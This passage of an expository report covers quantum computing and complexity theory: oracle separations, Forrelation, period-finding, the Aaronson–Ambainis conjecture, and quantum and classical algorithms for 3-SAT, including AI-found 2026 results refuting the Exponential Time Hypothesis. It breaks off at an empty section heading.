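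Aaronson (2004), in *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, extended the NP result to quantum computers with advice. The advice is a quantum state that depends only on the size of the input and may have been prepared in advance by someone with unlimited time. Aaronson proved that, relative to an oracle, quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time even with this help, although the state has so many amplitudes that it might seem able to hold the answers for every formula of a given size. The proof replaces the advice with random qubits. If the advice has p qubits, the program keeps at least 1/2ᵖ of its original chance of success. But with random qubits, a program that makes too few queries has an even smaller chance than that of finding many marked items, so the advice can't have been enough.

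### Forrelation and the opposite direction

If BQP lay inside NP, every "yes" from a quantum computer would have a short proof that an ordinary computer could check. Oracle results suggest that this is false too, and by a wide margin. These results compare BQP with the **polynomial hierarchy**, which extends NP. An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists. The hierarchy also includes questions that switch between "there is" and "for every" any fixed number of times, such as whether there is a move that wins against every reply. If P equals NP, the whole hierarchy equals P.

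Aaronson recalls in *Updates!* that he proposed a problem called Forrelation in 2009 as a candidate for separating BQP from the polynomial hierarchy, and that Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved the separation in 2018. The computer gets black-box access to two functions, f and g, which assign +1 or −1 to every n-bit string. It must decide whether the functions are random and unrelated or g is correlated with the Fourier transform of f. A round of Hadamard gates computes this transform, which measures how closely f matches each possible test of whether an odd number of selected bits are 1.

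In a two-variable example of the quantum method, f and g are both −1 on the string 11 and +1 on the other three. The computer starts with an amplitude of 1/2 on each string and uses f to flip the sign of 11. A round of Hadamard gates then leaves the amplitudes unchanged, because this f is its own Fourier transform. Using g to flip the sign of 11 again makes all four amplitudes equal, and a last round of Hadamard gates puts the computer in state 00, which the user reads with certainty. If g were +1 on every string, the chance of reading 00 would be only 1/4.

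For larger n, the final amplitude of the all-zeros string still equals the correlation between g and the transform of f. According to *The Acrobatics of BQP* (Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer, 2021), a single quantum query does better than guessing by a constant margin, while an ordinary computer needs on the order of 2ⁿᐟ²/n queries, or roughly 10 trillion for n = 100. Related pairs are rare among all pairs of functions. This matters because an AI proof from November 2026 rules out large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about purely random bits, as Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

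Raz and Tal had to show that the hierarchy can't solve this problem either. A machine in the hierarchy corresponds to a circuit with a fixed number of layers, in which OR gates stand for "there is" and AND gates for "for every". In the form given in *A stochastic calculus approach to the oracle separation of BQP and PH* (Wu, 2020), their result is that such a circuit, reading a table of N values, can beat random guessing by at most a power of log N divided by √N. A quantum algorithm has an advantage of order 1/log N. Since log N grows in proportion to n, the quantum advantage shrinks slowly enough for repetition to make the answer reliable, while the circuit's advantage shrinks exponentially.

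The circuits fail because the relation between f and g is spread over the whole table. A single value of f reveals almost nothing about a single value of g, and a circuit with few layers can't combine enough of these weak correlations. *IQP circuits for 2-Forrelation* (2026) proves the same separation for a quantum device weaker than a full quantum computer, in which the order of the gates makes no difference.

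It therefore seems that neither BQP nor NP contains the other. This counts against the popular argument that any large quantum advantage is a step towards solving NP-complete problems. Relative to these oracles, quantum computers can solve problems outside the entire polynomial hierarchy, but that ability gives them no fast way to find one marked string.

### How far to trust an oracle

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle relative to which P equals NP and another relative to which they differ. Many proofs in complexity theory **relativise**, meaning that they still work when every computer gets the same oracle. Such a proof can't settle P versus NP, because its conclusion would have to hold for both oracles. NP versus BQP has the same difficulty. Relative to an oracle that solves every problem in PSPACE, for example, P, NP and BQP are all equal.

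Aaronson and colleagues set out to find how freely the classes can move relative to one another. Their results and earlier ones together give oracles for very different worlds:

| Oracle | Can ordinary computers solve NP-complete problems fast? | Can quantum computers? | Are some problems easy only for quantum computers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solver for PSPACE problems | Yes | Yes | No |
| One with P = BQP and an infinite hierarchy | No | No | No |
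| A random function combined with Forrelation | No | No | Yes |
| One with P = NP but a larger BQP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One with NP inside BQP and an infinite hierarchy | No | Yes | Yes |

Most researchers think the real world resembles the third row. The last row is the world described by the popular argument, and Aaronson and colleagues showed that an oracle can produce it. They used Forrelation to encode information in the oracle so that it is available to quantum computers but hidden from ordinary ones. Nobody has found anything like this code in real NP-complete problems, but arguments that relativise can't rule it out.

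Oracles can also separate two classes that are in fact equal. IP is the class of problems in which an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover can convince a polynomial-time checker that the answer is "yes" by answering a series of questions, some of them random. Theorists already knew of oracles relative to which IP differs from PSPACE when Adi Shamir proved that the two are equal. They differ even relative to a random oracle, with probability 1. So the theorem of Bennett and colleagues doesn't guarantee a separation in the real world, even though it uses a random oracle.

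The oracle results don't apply to Shamir's proof because it turns a logical formula into arithmetic. It replaces "x and y" with x × y and "not x" with 1 − x, and evaluates the result at numbers other than 0 and 1. This requires the formula itself, which a black box that accepts only 0s and 1s doesn't provide. According to Aaronson and colleagues, almost all the known cases in which oracles misled theorists come from algebraic methods of this sort in interactive proofs.

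A fast quantum algorithm for 3-SAT would likewise have to use the content of the clauses. Aaronson complained in *A complexity theorist's (non)apology* (2007) that experts had dismissed the black-box bound as an attack on a straw man, while the claim it refutes kept appearing in hundreds of articles.

But the oracle theorems can't show that 3-SAT has no exploitable structure. The marriage problem from the start of the report would also need exponentially many queries if a computer could only check whether a proposed pairing was complete. Edmonds' method is fast because it uses the list of who would marry whom. Quantum algorithms can also benefit from structure. In November 2026 Aaronson described a quantum algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's AI, that takes only slightly more than polynomial time on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It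 works on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but apparently not on generic ones.

The case that quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently therefore rests partly on decades of failure to find structure that a quantum algorithm could use. It is weaker than the case for P ≠ NP. One commenter on Aaronson's 2007 post pointed out that researchers had spent far less time looking for quantum algorithms and had no quantum computers to experiment on. Another estimated the evidence at "hundreds of tons" for P ≠ NP and "merely a ton" for the quantum version.

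A standard argument against fast randomized algorithms for NP-complete problems also fails to carry over to quantum computers. If ordinary computers with coin flips could solve NP-complete problems quickly, they could solve everything in the polynomial hierarchy, which few researchers believe. The proof relies on making all the coin flips in advance and treating them as part of the input. A quantum computation has no coin flips to fix in advance, because its randomness appears only at the final measurement. This difference matters at least relative to the oracle in the last row of the table, where quantum computers solve NP problems quickly and the hierarchy doesn't collapse.

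### Two claimed proofs

A proof that NP-complete problems lie outside BQP would also have to prove P ≠ NP, using a method that doesn't relativise. Proving that BQP contains a problem outside NP is hard too, because that problem would also be outside P, so P would differ from PSPACE, which nobody has proved. The November 2026 proofs of the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP got past another famous obstacle, the "natural proofs" barrier. Aaronson attributes this to their use of diagonalization, the technique of ruling out each entry in a list, one by one, which also produces the oracles above. But those proofs concern circuits built from addition and multiplication, and they leave the quantum question open.

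Czerwinski (2023), in *NP-hard problems are not in BQP*, tried to apply the black-box bound to the concrete problem of deciding whether a program M accepts some n-bit input within t steps. The numbers n and t are written as strings of n and t ones, which makes the problem NP-complete. Without the time limit, no algorithm can decide this for every M. Czerwinski argued that black-box search is therefore the best possible method, and that this hardness carries over to the version with a time limit.

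*A Brief Note on a Recent Claim About NP-Hard Problems and BQP* (Chavrimootoo, 2024) examined an earlier version of Czerwinski's argument and found that a step Czerwinski called undecidable takes only exponential time, because a computer can run M for t steps on each of the 2ⁿ inputs. Czerwinski's October 2024 revision acknowledges this criticism but still appeals to undecidability when t is small. When t is very large, the argument has a different problem. The input contains t ones, so once t exceeds 2ⁿ, trying every possibility takes roughly t² steps, which is polynomial in the input's length.

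The more serious gap is that the black-box bound applies only if the computer can't read the text of M, and it can. The reasoning also seems to work when every machine has an oracle for PSPACE, where the conclusion is false. Czerwinski replies that the proof uses only polynomially long oracle queries, which generally don't relativise, but doesn't identify a step that would fail with that oracle.

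Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues (2024) claimed the opposite, announcing a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a version of SUBSET-SUM, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of integers add up to zero. Since this problem is NP-complete, the algorithm would put all of NP inside BQP. Their abstract gives the example of matching two images, which they say is possible in polynomial time "when amplitude amplification is not required". Amplitude amplification generalizes Grover's cycle, and it needs about 2⁵⁰ repetitions when there are 100 integers and only one subset works. Search is hard when solutions are rare, so an algorithm that is fast only without amplification has not solved the hard cases. To beat the 1997 bound, it would have to use the integers for more than checking whether a subset adds up to zero.

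### If P equals BQP

In December 2026 a rumour spread that someone had proved P = BQP, which would mean that an ordinary computer could solve any yes-or-no problem a quantum computer can, with at most a polynomial slowdown. OpenAI denied the rumour. A proof could not relativise, or hold relative to every oracle, because Forrelation separates the two classes relative to an oracle. The joint statement on cryptography from OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't support the rumour either. Ordinary computers could factor in polynomial time if P = BQP, but finding a fast factoring method would not prove that the classes are equal.

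Suppose P = BQP and a quantum computer can solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Then 3-SAT is in BQP and therefore in P, and since 3-SAT is NP-complete, P = NP. So if P = BQP, quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time only if ordinary computers can too.

A proof that P = BQP would not settle whether P equals NP. In the second row of the table, P equals BQP but NP-complete problems are still hard. *Quantum Computation Relative to Oracles* gives a more extreme case, an oracle relative to which P = BQP but NP problems with at most one solution are as hard as any problem an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time. Grover's speedup could also still hold if P = BQP, because the equation allows ordinary computers to be slower by any fixed power, and 2ⁿ is only the square of 2ⁿᐟ².

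## What structure a large quantum speedup needs

Factoring resembles 3-SAT in that a solution is easy to check but there are far too many candidates to try. A quantum computer that tested possible divisors in superposition would gain only Grover's quadratic speedup. Shor's algorithm does far better because it uses the number to define a repeating sequence, finds how many steps the sequence takes to repeat, and calculates the factors from that instead of searching for them.

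### The period in the powers of 2

To factor 15, take the powers of 2, starting from 2⁰, and keep only the remainders after division by 15:

1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, …

The sequence repeats every four steps, so its period is 4, and 2⁴ leaves a remainder of 1. That means 15 divides 2⁴ − 1, which equals (2² − 1) × (2² + 1), or 3 × 5. For larger numbers, the two bracketed terms are rarely the factors themselves, but each often shares a factor with the number, which an ordinary computer can extract quickly. If that fails, the user starts again with another base in place of 2. The hard part is finding the period, which can have hundreds of digits for a 600-digit number, so writing out the sequence until it repeats is impractical.

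In the quantum version, four qubits hold the exponents 0 to 15 in equal superposition, and a circuit writes each remainder into extra qubits. Suppose the user measures the extra qubits and reads 4. The exponents left in the superposition are 2, 6, 10 and 14, each with amplitude 1/2. Their spacing is the period, but measuring the exponent now would give only one of them. The next run would probably leave a different set, such as 3, 7, 11 and 15, so combining readings from many runs doesn't help.

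The quantum Fourier transform, which is related to the round of Hadamard gates, avoids this problem. It spreads each exponent x over all the results y from 0 to 15. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so they have a direction as well as a size. The amplitude that x contributes to y points at an angle of xy/16 of a full turn.

| Result y | Directions of the contributions from 2, 6, 10 and 14 | Chance of reading y |
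|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | 0 |
| 2 | 90°, 270°, 90°, 270° | 0 |
| 3 | 135°, 45°, 315°, 225° | 0 |
| 4 | 180°, 180°, 180°, 180° | 1/4 |

The pattern continues, so the user reads 0, 4, 8 or 12, each with probability 1/4. Starting from 3, 7, 11 and 15 would turn all the arrows for a given result by the same angle, so these probabilities would not change. Dividing the reading by 16 gives 1/4 for a reading of 4 and 3/4 for a reading of 12, and the denominator of both is the period. A reading of 8 gives 1/2, whose denominator is not the period, and a reading of 0 gives no information about the period. Half of all runs therefore give the correct period, and the user can check any guess with one calculation.

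The unwanted results cancel only because the sequence is regular along its whole length. In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, Aaronson and Ambainis (2014) found this kind of global regularity in most of the large speedups then known. The seven-clause formula, with its single satisfying assignment, has no such regularity.

### Problems with too little structure

Period-finding only has to work on sequences that repeat. Computer scientists call such a guarantee about the input a **promise**. Without a promise, the possible speedup is much smaller, at least in the query model. In 1998 Robert Beals and colleagues proved that if a quantum computer needs T queries to compute a yes-or-no function defined on every string of N bits, an ordinary computer needs at most about T⁶.

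*Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem* (Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) lowered this to T⁴. An older theorem bounds the ordinary computer's queries by the product of two quantities, each of which is at most a constant times T². The first is the largest number of separate groups of bits in an input such that flipping any one group changes the answer. A quantum algorithm has to detect a flip in any of these groups, so the reasoning behind Grover's limit gives the bound. The second is the degree of the polynomial that computes the function, which the paper bounds using Hao Huang's 2019 theorem. The fourth power can't be lowered further, apart from logarithmic factors, because Andris Ambainis and colleagues had already constructed a function that reaches it.

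Quantum speedups can be much larger when the input is guaranteed to satisfy some condition, called a promise. In *Separations Between Randomized and Exact Quantum Query Complexity for Boolean Functions*, Ye (2026) constructed promise problems that a quantum computer solves with certainty in a fixed number of queries, however long the input. A randomized classical computer must read nearly N bits of an N-bit input to solve them.

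But a promise isn't always enough for a large speedup. In the collision problem, the input is a list of N numbers that are either all different or arranged so that each appears exactly twice. An ordinary computer needs about √N queries to tell which, and a quantum computer needs about the cube root of N. For a million numbers, that is roughly 1,000 queries versus 100. A single quantum query is almost enough. The computer can look up all the positions in superposition and measure the number it finds, which, if the numbers repeat, leaves an equal superposition of the two positions holding that number. But measuring the positions gives only one of them and destroys the information about the other.

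Aaronson and Ambainis proved more generally that if a quantum computer can solve a problem with T queries, and the answer stays the same when someone shuffles the input's positions and renames its values, then an ordinary computer needs at most about T⁷ queries. André Chailloux later reduced the exponent to 3 and dropped the condition on renaming. The theorem does not apply to period-finding because shuffling 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8 would destroy the period.

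### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

These theorems leave out many problems, and Aaronson and Ambainis wanted a statement that covered all promises. Their intuition that a huge speedup requires a promise very few inputs satisfy is false if taken literally. A version of Simon's problem, which inspired Shor, is a counterexample. The task is to tell inputs that encode a function with a hidden repeating pattern from inputs that differ from all of those in at least a tenth of their bits. Almost every input satisfies this promise, and the quantum speedup is still exponential. However, a program that always answers "no pattern" is right on almost every input without reading any of it, so the conjecture had to be about *most* inputs.

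In its computational form, the conjecture applies to any quantum algorithm that makes T queries to a string of bits and then answers "yes" with some probability. If it is true, a classical algorithm can estimate that probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of strings, using a number of queries that is polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/δ and doesn't depend on the string's length.

The other form is purely about polynomials. Beals and colleagues had shown that the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" after T queries is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most 2T. For example, a quantum computer can tell with one query whether two bits x and y differ, and its probability of answering "yes" is x + y − 2xy, which has degree 2. The **influence** of a variable is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. In the example, flipping either bit always changes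 the value from 0 to 1 or back, so both influences are 1. The conjecture was that if a polynomial of degree d stays between 0 and 1 on all inputs and has variance at least ε, some variable has influence at least a fixed power of ε/d.

A program that outputs one of a million bits, chosen at random, shows why the variance matters. No bit has an influence above 10⁻¹². But the program's probability of answering "yes" is the average of the bits, which for random bits is almost always very close to one half, so a simulator can output one half without reading any of them. A majority vote of the bits has a much higher variance, and each bit still has little influence, but the degree of the vote's polynomial grows with the number of bits.

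Influential variables let an ordinary program simulate the quantum algorithm. The program reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the polynomial is nearly constant. The influences initially add up to at most 2T, and each reading reduces that total on average, so the program can't run for long.

### From a withdrawn proof to a computer-checked one

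The computational form had circulated since about 1999, and Aaronson presented the polynomial form in a lecture in 2008. For general polynomials, the known lower bounds on influence shrank exponentially with the degree, so they gave only an exponentially slow simulation. In November 2019, Keller and Klein announced a proof in *Quantum speedups need structure*. The proof was flawed, and Keller withdrew the paper 23 days later.

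*Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, August 2026) settled the computational form for parallel algorithms, which send their queries in a few large batches. For any fixed number of batches, the ordinary simulation needs only polynomially many queries. The proof tracks how a quantum algorithm spreads its queries over the input, as the proof of Grover's limit does, instead of using polynomials. Even the case of a single batch had been open, and it matters because one batch is enough for period-finding, Simon's problem and Forrelation.

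The full proof came in November. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes how instances of an unreleased Anthropic model, working in a system built at the company Physical Superintelligence, wrote the proof on the third day of a run. The proof assistant Lean then checked it. The first version guaranteed an influence of at least (ε/d)²², and the models improved the exponent to 11 and then to 7.

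The proof relies on certificates, which for a yes-or-no function are sets of bits in an input that settle the answer whatever the other bits are. Any certificate for "yes" must share a bit with any certificate for "no", since otherwise one input could contain both. If a "no" certificate has only five bits, at least one of them appears in a fifth or more of the "yes" certificates. The difficult step is turning this overlap into a bound on influence. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain that the argument needs certificates whose bits carry fractional weights. Bounded polynomials of low degree always have certificates of this kind with small total weight. The proof applies the influence bound to these polynomials through yes-or-no functions, each of which is "yes" when the polynomial's value is above a particular threshold.

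Within days, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) gave a second proof in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had worked on their approach for four months with the help of ChatGPT, and Turturean's inequality supplied the one ingredient they lacked.

### What the theorem limits

The theorem limits how often a computer must read its input. Swayne (2026) pointed out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that it does not limit total running time. An ordinary program might need few readings but exponentially many steps to work out which bit to read next. The bound on the number of readings can also be enormous. Turturean's is (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸), or about 7 × 10³⁴ for T = 10 quantum queries and ε = δ = 0.1. Huffstutler and colleagues' bound, for a closely related version of the problem, grows only as the sixth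 power of the number of quantum queries.

The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem on a random function that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time, while an ordinary computer needs exponentially many queries. The task is to find a list of strings that together form a codeword of a given error-correcting code, where the function maps each string to 0. An ordinary computer can easily check a solution. So a huge speedup is possible even when the black box has no pattern, although in this case the code supplies a great deal of structure.

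Finally, the theorem allows exceptions, and these can include all the inputs that matter most for search. A long random string of bits almost certainly contains a 1, so a program that always reports finding a 1 is nearly always right. Strings with a single 1 or none, the hard case for Grover's algorithm, are vanishingly rare. The older bounds of Bennett and colleagues and of Beals and colleagues cover that case, so they remain the relevant ones for black-box search.

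### A formula is not a black box

None of these results limits an algorithm that reads the formula itself. A 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses fits into about 10,000 bits, which any computer can read in a fraction of a second. All the difficulty lies in the computation that follows, so counting how often the algorithm reads its input doesn't measure it. In factoring, the number is also given in full, and the digits of 15, for example, show no periodic pattern. Shor found the period in a function computed from the number. Someone might yet find a function that can be computed from a formula and has a global pattern revealing whether the formula has a solution.

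At a panel that Aaronson, Childs and colleagues (2025) wrote up in *Future of Quantum Computing*, Andrew Childs said that large quantum speedups need special structure, but that researchers don't understand well what those structures look like. Aram Harrow suggested that the need for structure "might reflect the need to be able to prove things". Researchers don't have large quantum computers to experiment on, so they mostly know about the speedups they can prove, and those tend to occur in tidy problems.

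Even so, NP-complete problems are an unpromising place to look for such a pattern. Every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT, so the pattern would have to be present whether the formula encodes a timetable, a map or a cipher whose designers tried to remove every pattern. Formulas that encode factoring do have the periodicity that Shor's algorithm uses, and a quantum computer can solve them by translating them back into factoring problems. Nobody has found a similar pattern that all formulas share. But a problem's ability to encode every other problem in its class doesn't by itself rule out a quantum speedup. Some problems in quantum simulation can encode everything in BQP, and quantum computers solve them quickly. At the panel, Aaronson said this was because such problems contain the whole structure of quantum mechanics, which a logical formula does not.

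Aaronson's *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?* (2022) proposes a "law of conservation of weirdness", which says that every problem with an exponential quantum speedup has some unusual property that lets the amplitude concentrate on the unknown right answer. In factoring, that property is periodicity. Another example is the structure of a maze made of two branching trees joined at their tips, where a quantum computer finds the exit exponentially faster than an ordinary one. Aaronson generalised the law from three decades of examples, calls it only "the conjecture to beat", and hopes it is false. Harrow's remark applies here, since the examples are mostly ones that someone could analyse. The November theorem partly addresses that worry because it proves one version of the law for black boxes, and the proof covers algorithms that nobody has thought of yet.

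A problem can also have structure that doesn't help. The graph isomorphism problem is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Its symmetries resemble those behind Shor's algorithm, except that the order in which they are combined matters. Mark Ettinger, Peter Høyer and Emanuel Knill showed in 1997 that a quantum computer needs only polynomially many queries for a broad family of such problems. But extracting the answer from the results may take an exponentially large circuit, and in 2022 Aaronson noted that 27 years of attempts to find a fast quantum algorithm for graph isomorphism had failed.

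A useful pattern in formulas would also have to help quantum computers much more than ordinary ones. Known algorithms that solve 3-SAT faster than brute-force search already exploit its structure, and they run on ordinary computers.

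## Quantum and classical algorithms for satisfiability

The simplest algorithm that beats Grover's search on 3-SAT, published by Uwe Schöning in 1999, runs on an ordinary computer. It starts from a random assignment. If any clause is false, it picks one such clause and flips the value of one of its three variables, chosen at random. It repeats this up to 3n times for n variables, then starts again from a new random assignment if it hasn't found a solution.

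Suppose the program is working on the seven-clause formula, whose only solution is 101, and has reached 001. The only false clause is then (x or y or not-z). Flipping x gives the solution, while flipping y or z leads away from it, so the next step moves toward the solution with probability 1/3. This probability is at least 1/3 for any satisfiable 3-SAT formula. All three literals of a false clause are false, and a solution makes at least one of them true, so at least one of the three variables has the wrong value. Reading the clause therefore narrows an error down to three variables, which querying a black box never does.

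A walk with these odds usually drifts away from the solution, but one that starts with d wrong variables still reaches it with probability (1/2)ᵈ. Each variable in a random starting assignment is right half the time. It contributes a factor of 1 if right and ½ if wrong, which averages to ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4. A walk therefore succeeds with probability about (3/4)ⁿ, and the program needs about (4/3)ⁿ walks. Textbooks usually give this as 1.334ⁿ, rounding up to absorb smaller factors.

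Grover's search needs about (√2)ⁿ, or 1.414ⁿ, queries for n variables. If one flip takes as long as one quantum query, Grover's search and the random walk on an ordinary computer are about level at 100 variables, where the walk method needs 3 × 10¹² walks of 300 flips each, or 9 × 10¹⁴ flips. At 200 variables the ordinary computer is about 170 times faster, and its advantage keeps growing as variables are added.

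### Quantum versions of the walk and of backtracking

A quantum computer can also run Schöning's walk, which makes it faster than a classical computer again. It uses **amplitude amplification**, a generalisation of Grover's cycle that Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and others developed. The method works on any randomised algorithm whose successes a computer can recognise. Qubits in superposition replace the random choices of the starting assignment and the variable to flip at each step, so the final state contains every possible walk. If a walk succeeds with probability p, the successful walks have a combined amplitude of √p.

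Each cycle flips the sign of the successful walks, runs the algorithm backwards, flips the sign of everything except the starting state, and runs the algorithm forwards again. As in Grover's search, this rotates the state by twice its initial angle. About (π/4)/√p cycles are enough, whereas an ordinary computer would need about 1/p repetitions. For Schöning's walk, the number of cycles grows as (4/3)ⁿᐟ², or about 1.155ⁿ. With 100 variables, the quantum computer needs about 1.4 million cycles.

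Most practical solvers use **backtracking** instead. They set one variable at a time, and when a clause becomes false, they undo the last choice and try the other value. The choices form a tree, and the running time is roughly T, the number of nodes in the tree. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives the example of a 1985 algorithm by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer that takes about φⁿ steps, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio.

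Amplitude amplification doesn't suit these trees because a program that flips a coin at every branch reaches a given node at depth d with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which can be far smaller than 1/T in a lopsided tree. In 2015 Ashley Montanaro avoided this problem with an algorithm that spreads amplitude from each node to its neighbours. If the tree contains a solution, a pattern of amplitudes along the path from the root to the solution is unchanged by the spreading, and a state that starts at the root overlaps with this pattern. If there is no solution, the state has no comparable pattern to overlap with. About √(Tn) steps are enough to tell the two cases apart.

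Montanaro's method turns a running time of bⁿ into roughly (√b)ⁿ. *Polynomial-Space Quantum Algorithms from Classical Branching* (2026) works out the consequences for other NP-hard problems, such as finding the fewest points whose removal leaves a network without loops. The best listed classical bound for that problem is 1.7347ⁿ, and a quantum walk would lower it to about 1.317ⁿ, provided the classical algorithm is a plain tree of choices. Some of the cleverest classical algorithms don't have this structure, including a fast one for a related problem that solves some parts completely before it uses the results, so the quantum walk can't be applied to it directly.

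| Method for 3-SAT | Computer | Growth | At 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every assignment | Ordinary | 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer's backtracking | Ordinary | 1.618ⁿ | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Grover's search | Quantum | 1.414ⁿ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Schöning's walk | Ordinary | 1.334ⁿ | 3 × 10¹² |
| Quantum walk on the 1985 backtracking tree | Quantum | 1.272ⁿ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Schöning's walk with amplitude amplification | Quantum | 1.155ⁿ | 2 × 10⁶ |

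The table leaves out polynomial factors, such as the length of each walk, and the much slower speed of quantum operations compared with ordinary ones. It also lists worst-case guarantees, and performance on typical formulas may differ. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) reports evidence, partly numerical, that the quantum heuristic QAOA scales better than strong classical heuristics on large random formulas with wide clauses. Even there, the improvement is only a smaller constant in the exponent, and it is less likely to extend to industrial formulas, whose structure classical solvers exploit well.

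### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Every entry in the table has the form cⁿ, and decades of work had only made c smaller. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that, for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. This conjecture is called the **Exponential Time Hypothesis** (ETH).

Under the **Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis** (SETH), the running time of every algorithm for k-SAT, where clauses can have up to k literals, approaches 2ⁿ as k grows. Schöning's walk follows this pattern, taking about (2 − 2/k)ⁿ steps, which is 1.5ⁿ for k = 4 and 1.8ⁿ for k = 10. The speaker in an undated lecture, *On the Strong Exponential*, thought SETH was false and called this a minority opinion. Theorists also use a quantum counterpart, QSETH, in which the barrier is about 2ⁿᐟ², the running time of Grover's search.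 *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) uses QSETH to derive limits on quantum algorithms for other problems.

All three hypotheses were refuted in October 2026, at least for clauses of fixed width. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. OpenAI's preprint is dated 17 October, and the company announced it on the 26th. Both algorithms are deterministic and count the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. When the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, OpenAI's algorithm runs in time of order exp(n/√log n), as summarised by Aaronson (2026). For other formulas the exponent has an extra factor of log log n.

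Lean checked both results. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, noted that OpenAI's formal version proves a slightly weaker bound, with log log n squared, than its paper does. That bound still refutes ETH. Lean can't verify that a formal statement expresses the intended claim, so Szeider checked the statement separately and found it correct.

### How the new algorithms count

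Counting a formula's solutions is much easier when the formula splits into parts that share no variables. If 100 variables split into two such groups of 50, a program can count the solutions for each group and multiply, so it tries about 2⁵¹ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The variables in hard formulas are too interconnected to split this way. The main text of OpenAI's preprint describes an algorithm that alters the formula until it splits, then recovers the original formula's count.

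Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the method with two clauses, (x or y) and (y or z), which share y and together have five solutions. They write each clause as an arithmetic expression that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up the products over all eight assignments gives 5. They then replace y in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)y + Tz. The clause is unchanged at T = 0, but at T = 1 it becomes (z or z), so the clauses no longer share a variable and the total is a product of two easy counts, 3 × 1 = 3. In general the total is 5 − 2T. A program that has the value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1 can therefore calculate the total at T = 0 as 3 + 2 = 5.

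With more variables, the line becomes a curve of high degree, and the program needs the curve's value and several rates of change at many settings of T. The rates of change take a lot of computation because the formula splits only at exactly the chosen setting. Even there, a tangled formula doesn't split completely, so the program must go through every combination of values for summaries shared between the groups, such as how many variables in a group are true. Much of the proof is about keeping the computation for all these steps low at once.

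Like Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE, the method turns logic into arithmetic, so the limits on black-box search don't apply to it.

Anthropic's algorithm works differently, as *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes in detail. It converts the formula into K tables of numbers, where every pair of tables shares a string of bits, and the count is a sum over all settings of those bits. The algorithm rewrites the condition that two tables agree on their shared bits as a sum of simpler terms, some of them negative. Each term takes little computation to sum in its own order. The algorithm then merges tables into groups and repeats the process. Each level of this recursion squares the number of tables and divides the exponent per shared bit by about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which produces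 the square root in the running time.

### Why practice is unchanged

The function √log n grows so slowly that doubling it requires raising n to the fourth power. The algorithms also have large overheads. Szeider found a threshold of 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses for the better of OpenAI's two algorithms. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. For the algorithm in the preprint's main text, the threshold is 2 to the power 10¹⁰ variables.

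Passing the threshold doesn't bring an immediate gain either. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with at most a few clauses per variable and found that the guaranteed running time stays above 2ⁿ until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm needs about 2 to the power 2.2 trillion variables to beat the best earlier algorithms on general 3-SAT, and that Majdoddin's own improvements reduce this to 2 to the power 8.6 billion. Majdoddin also proved that, in a simplified cost model, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the earlier ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Better engineering won't bring that threshold down to a practical size, although a different kind of algorithm might.

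The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow expects no version of the new method to help with formulas that people need to solve. In an earlier post, he predicted that it "will never beat CDCL" (conflict-driven clause learning), the method behind most solvers that work well in practice. CDCL is a form of backtracking that adds a new clause after each dead end to avoid repeating the mistake. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow (2026) points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the problems we care about.

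### What the refutation means for quantum search

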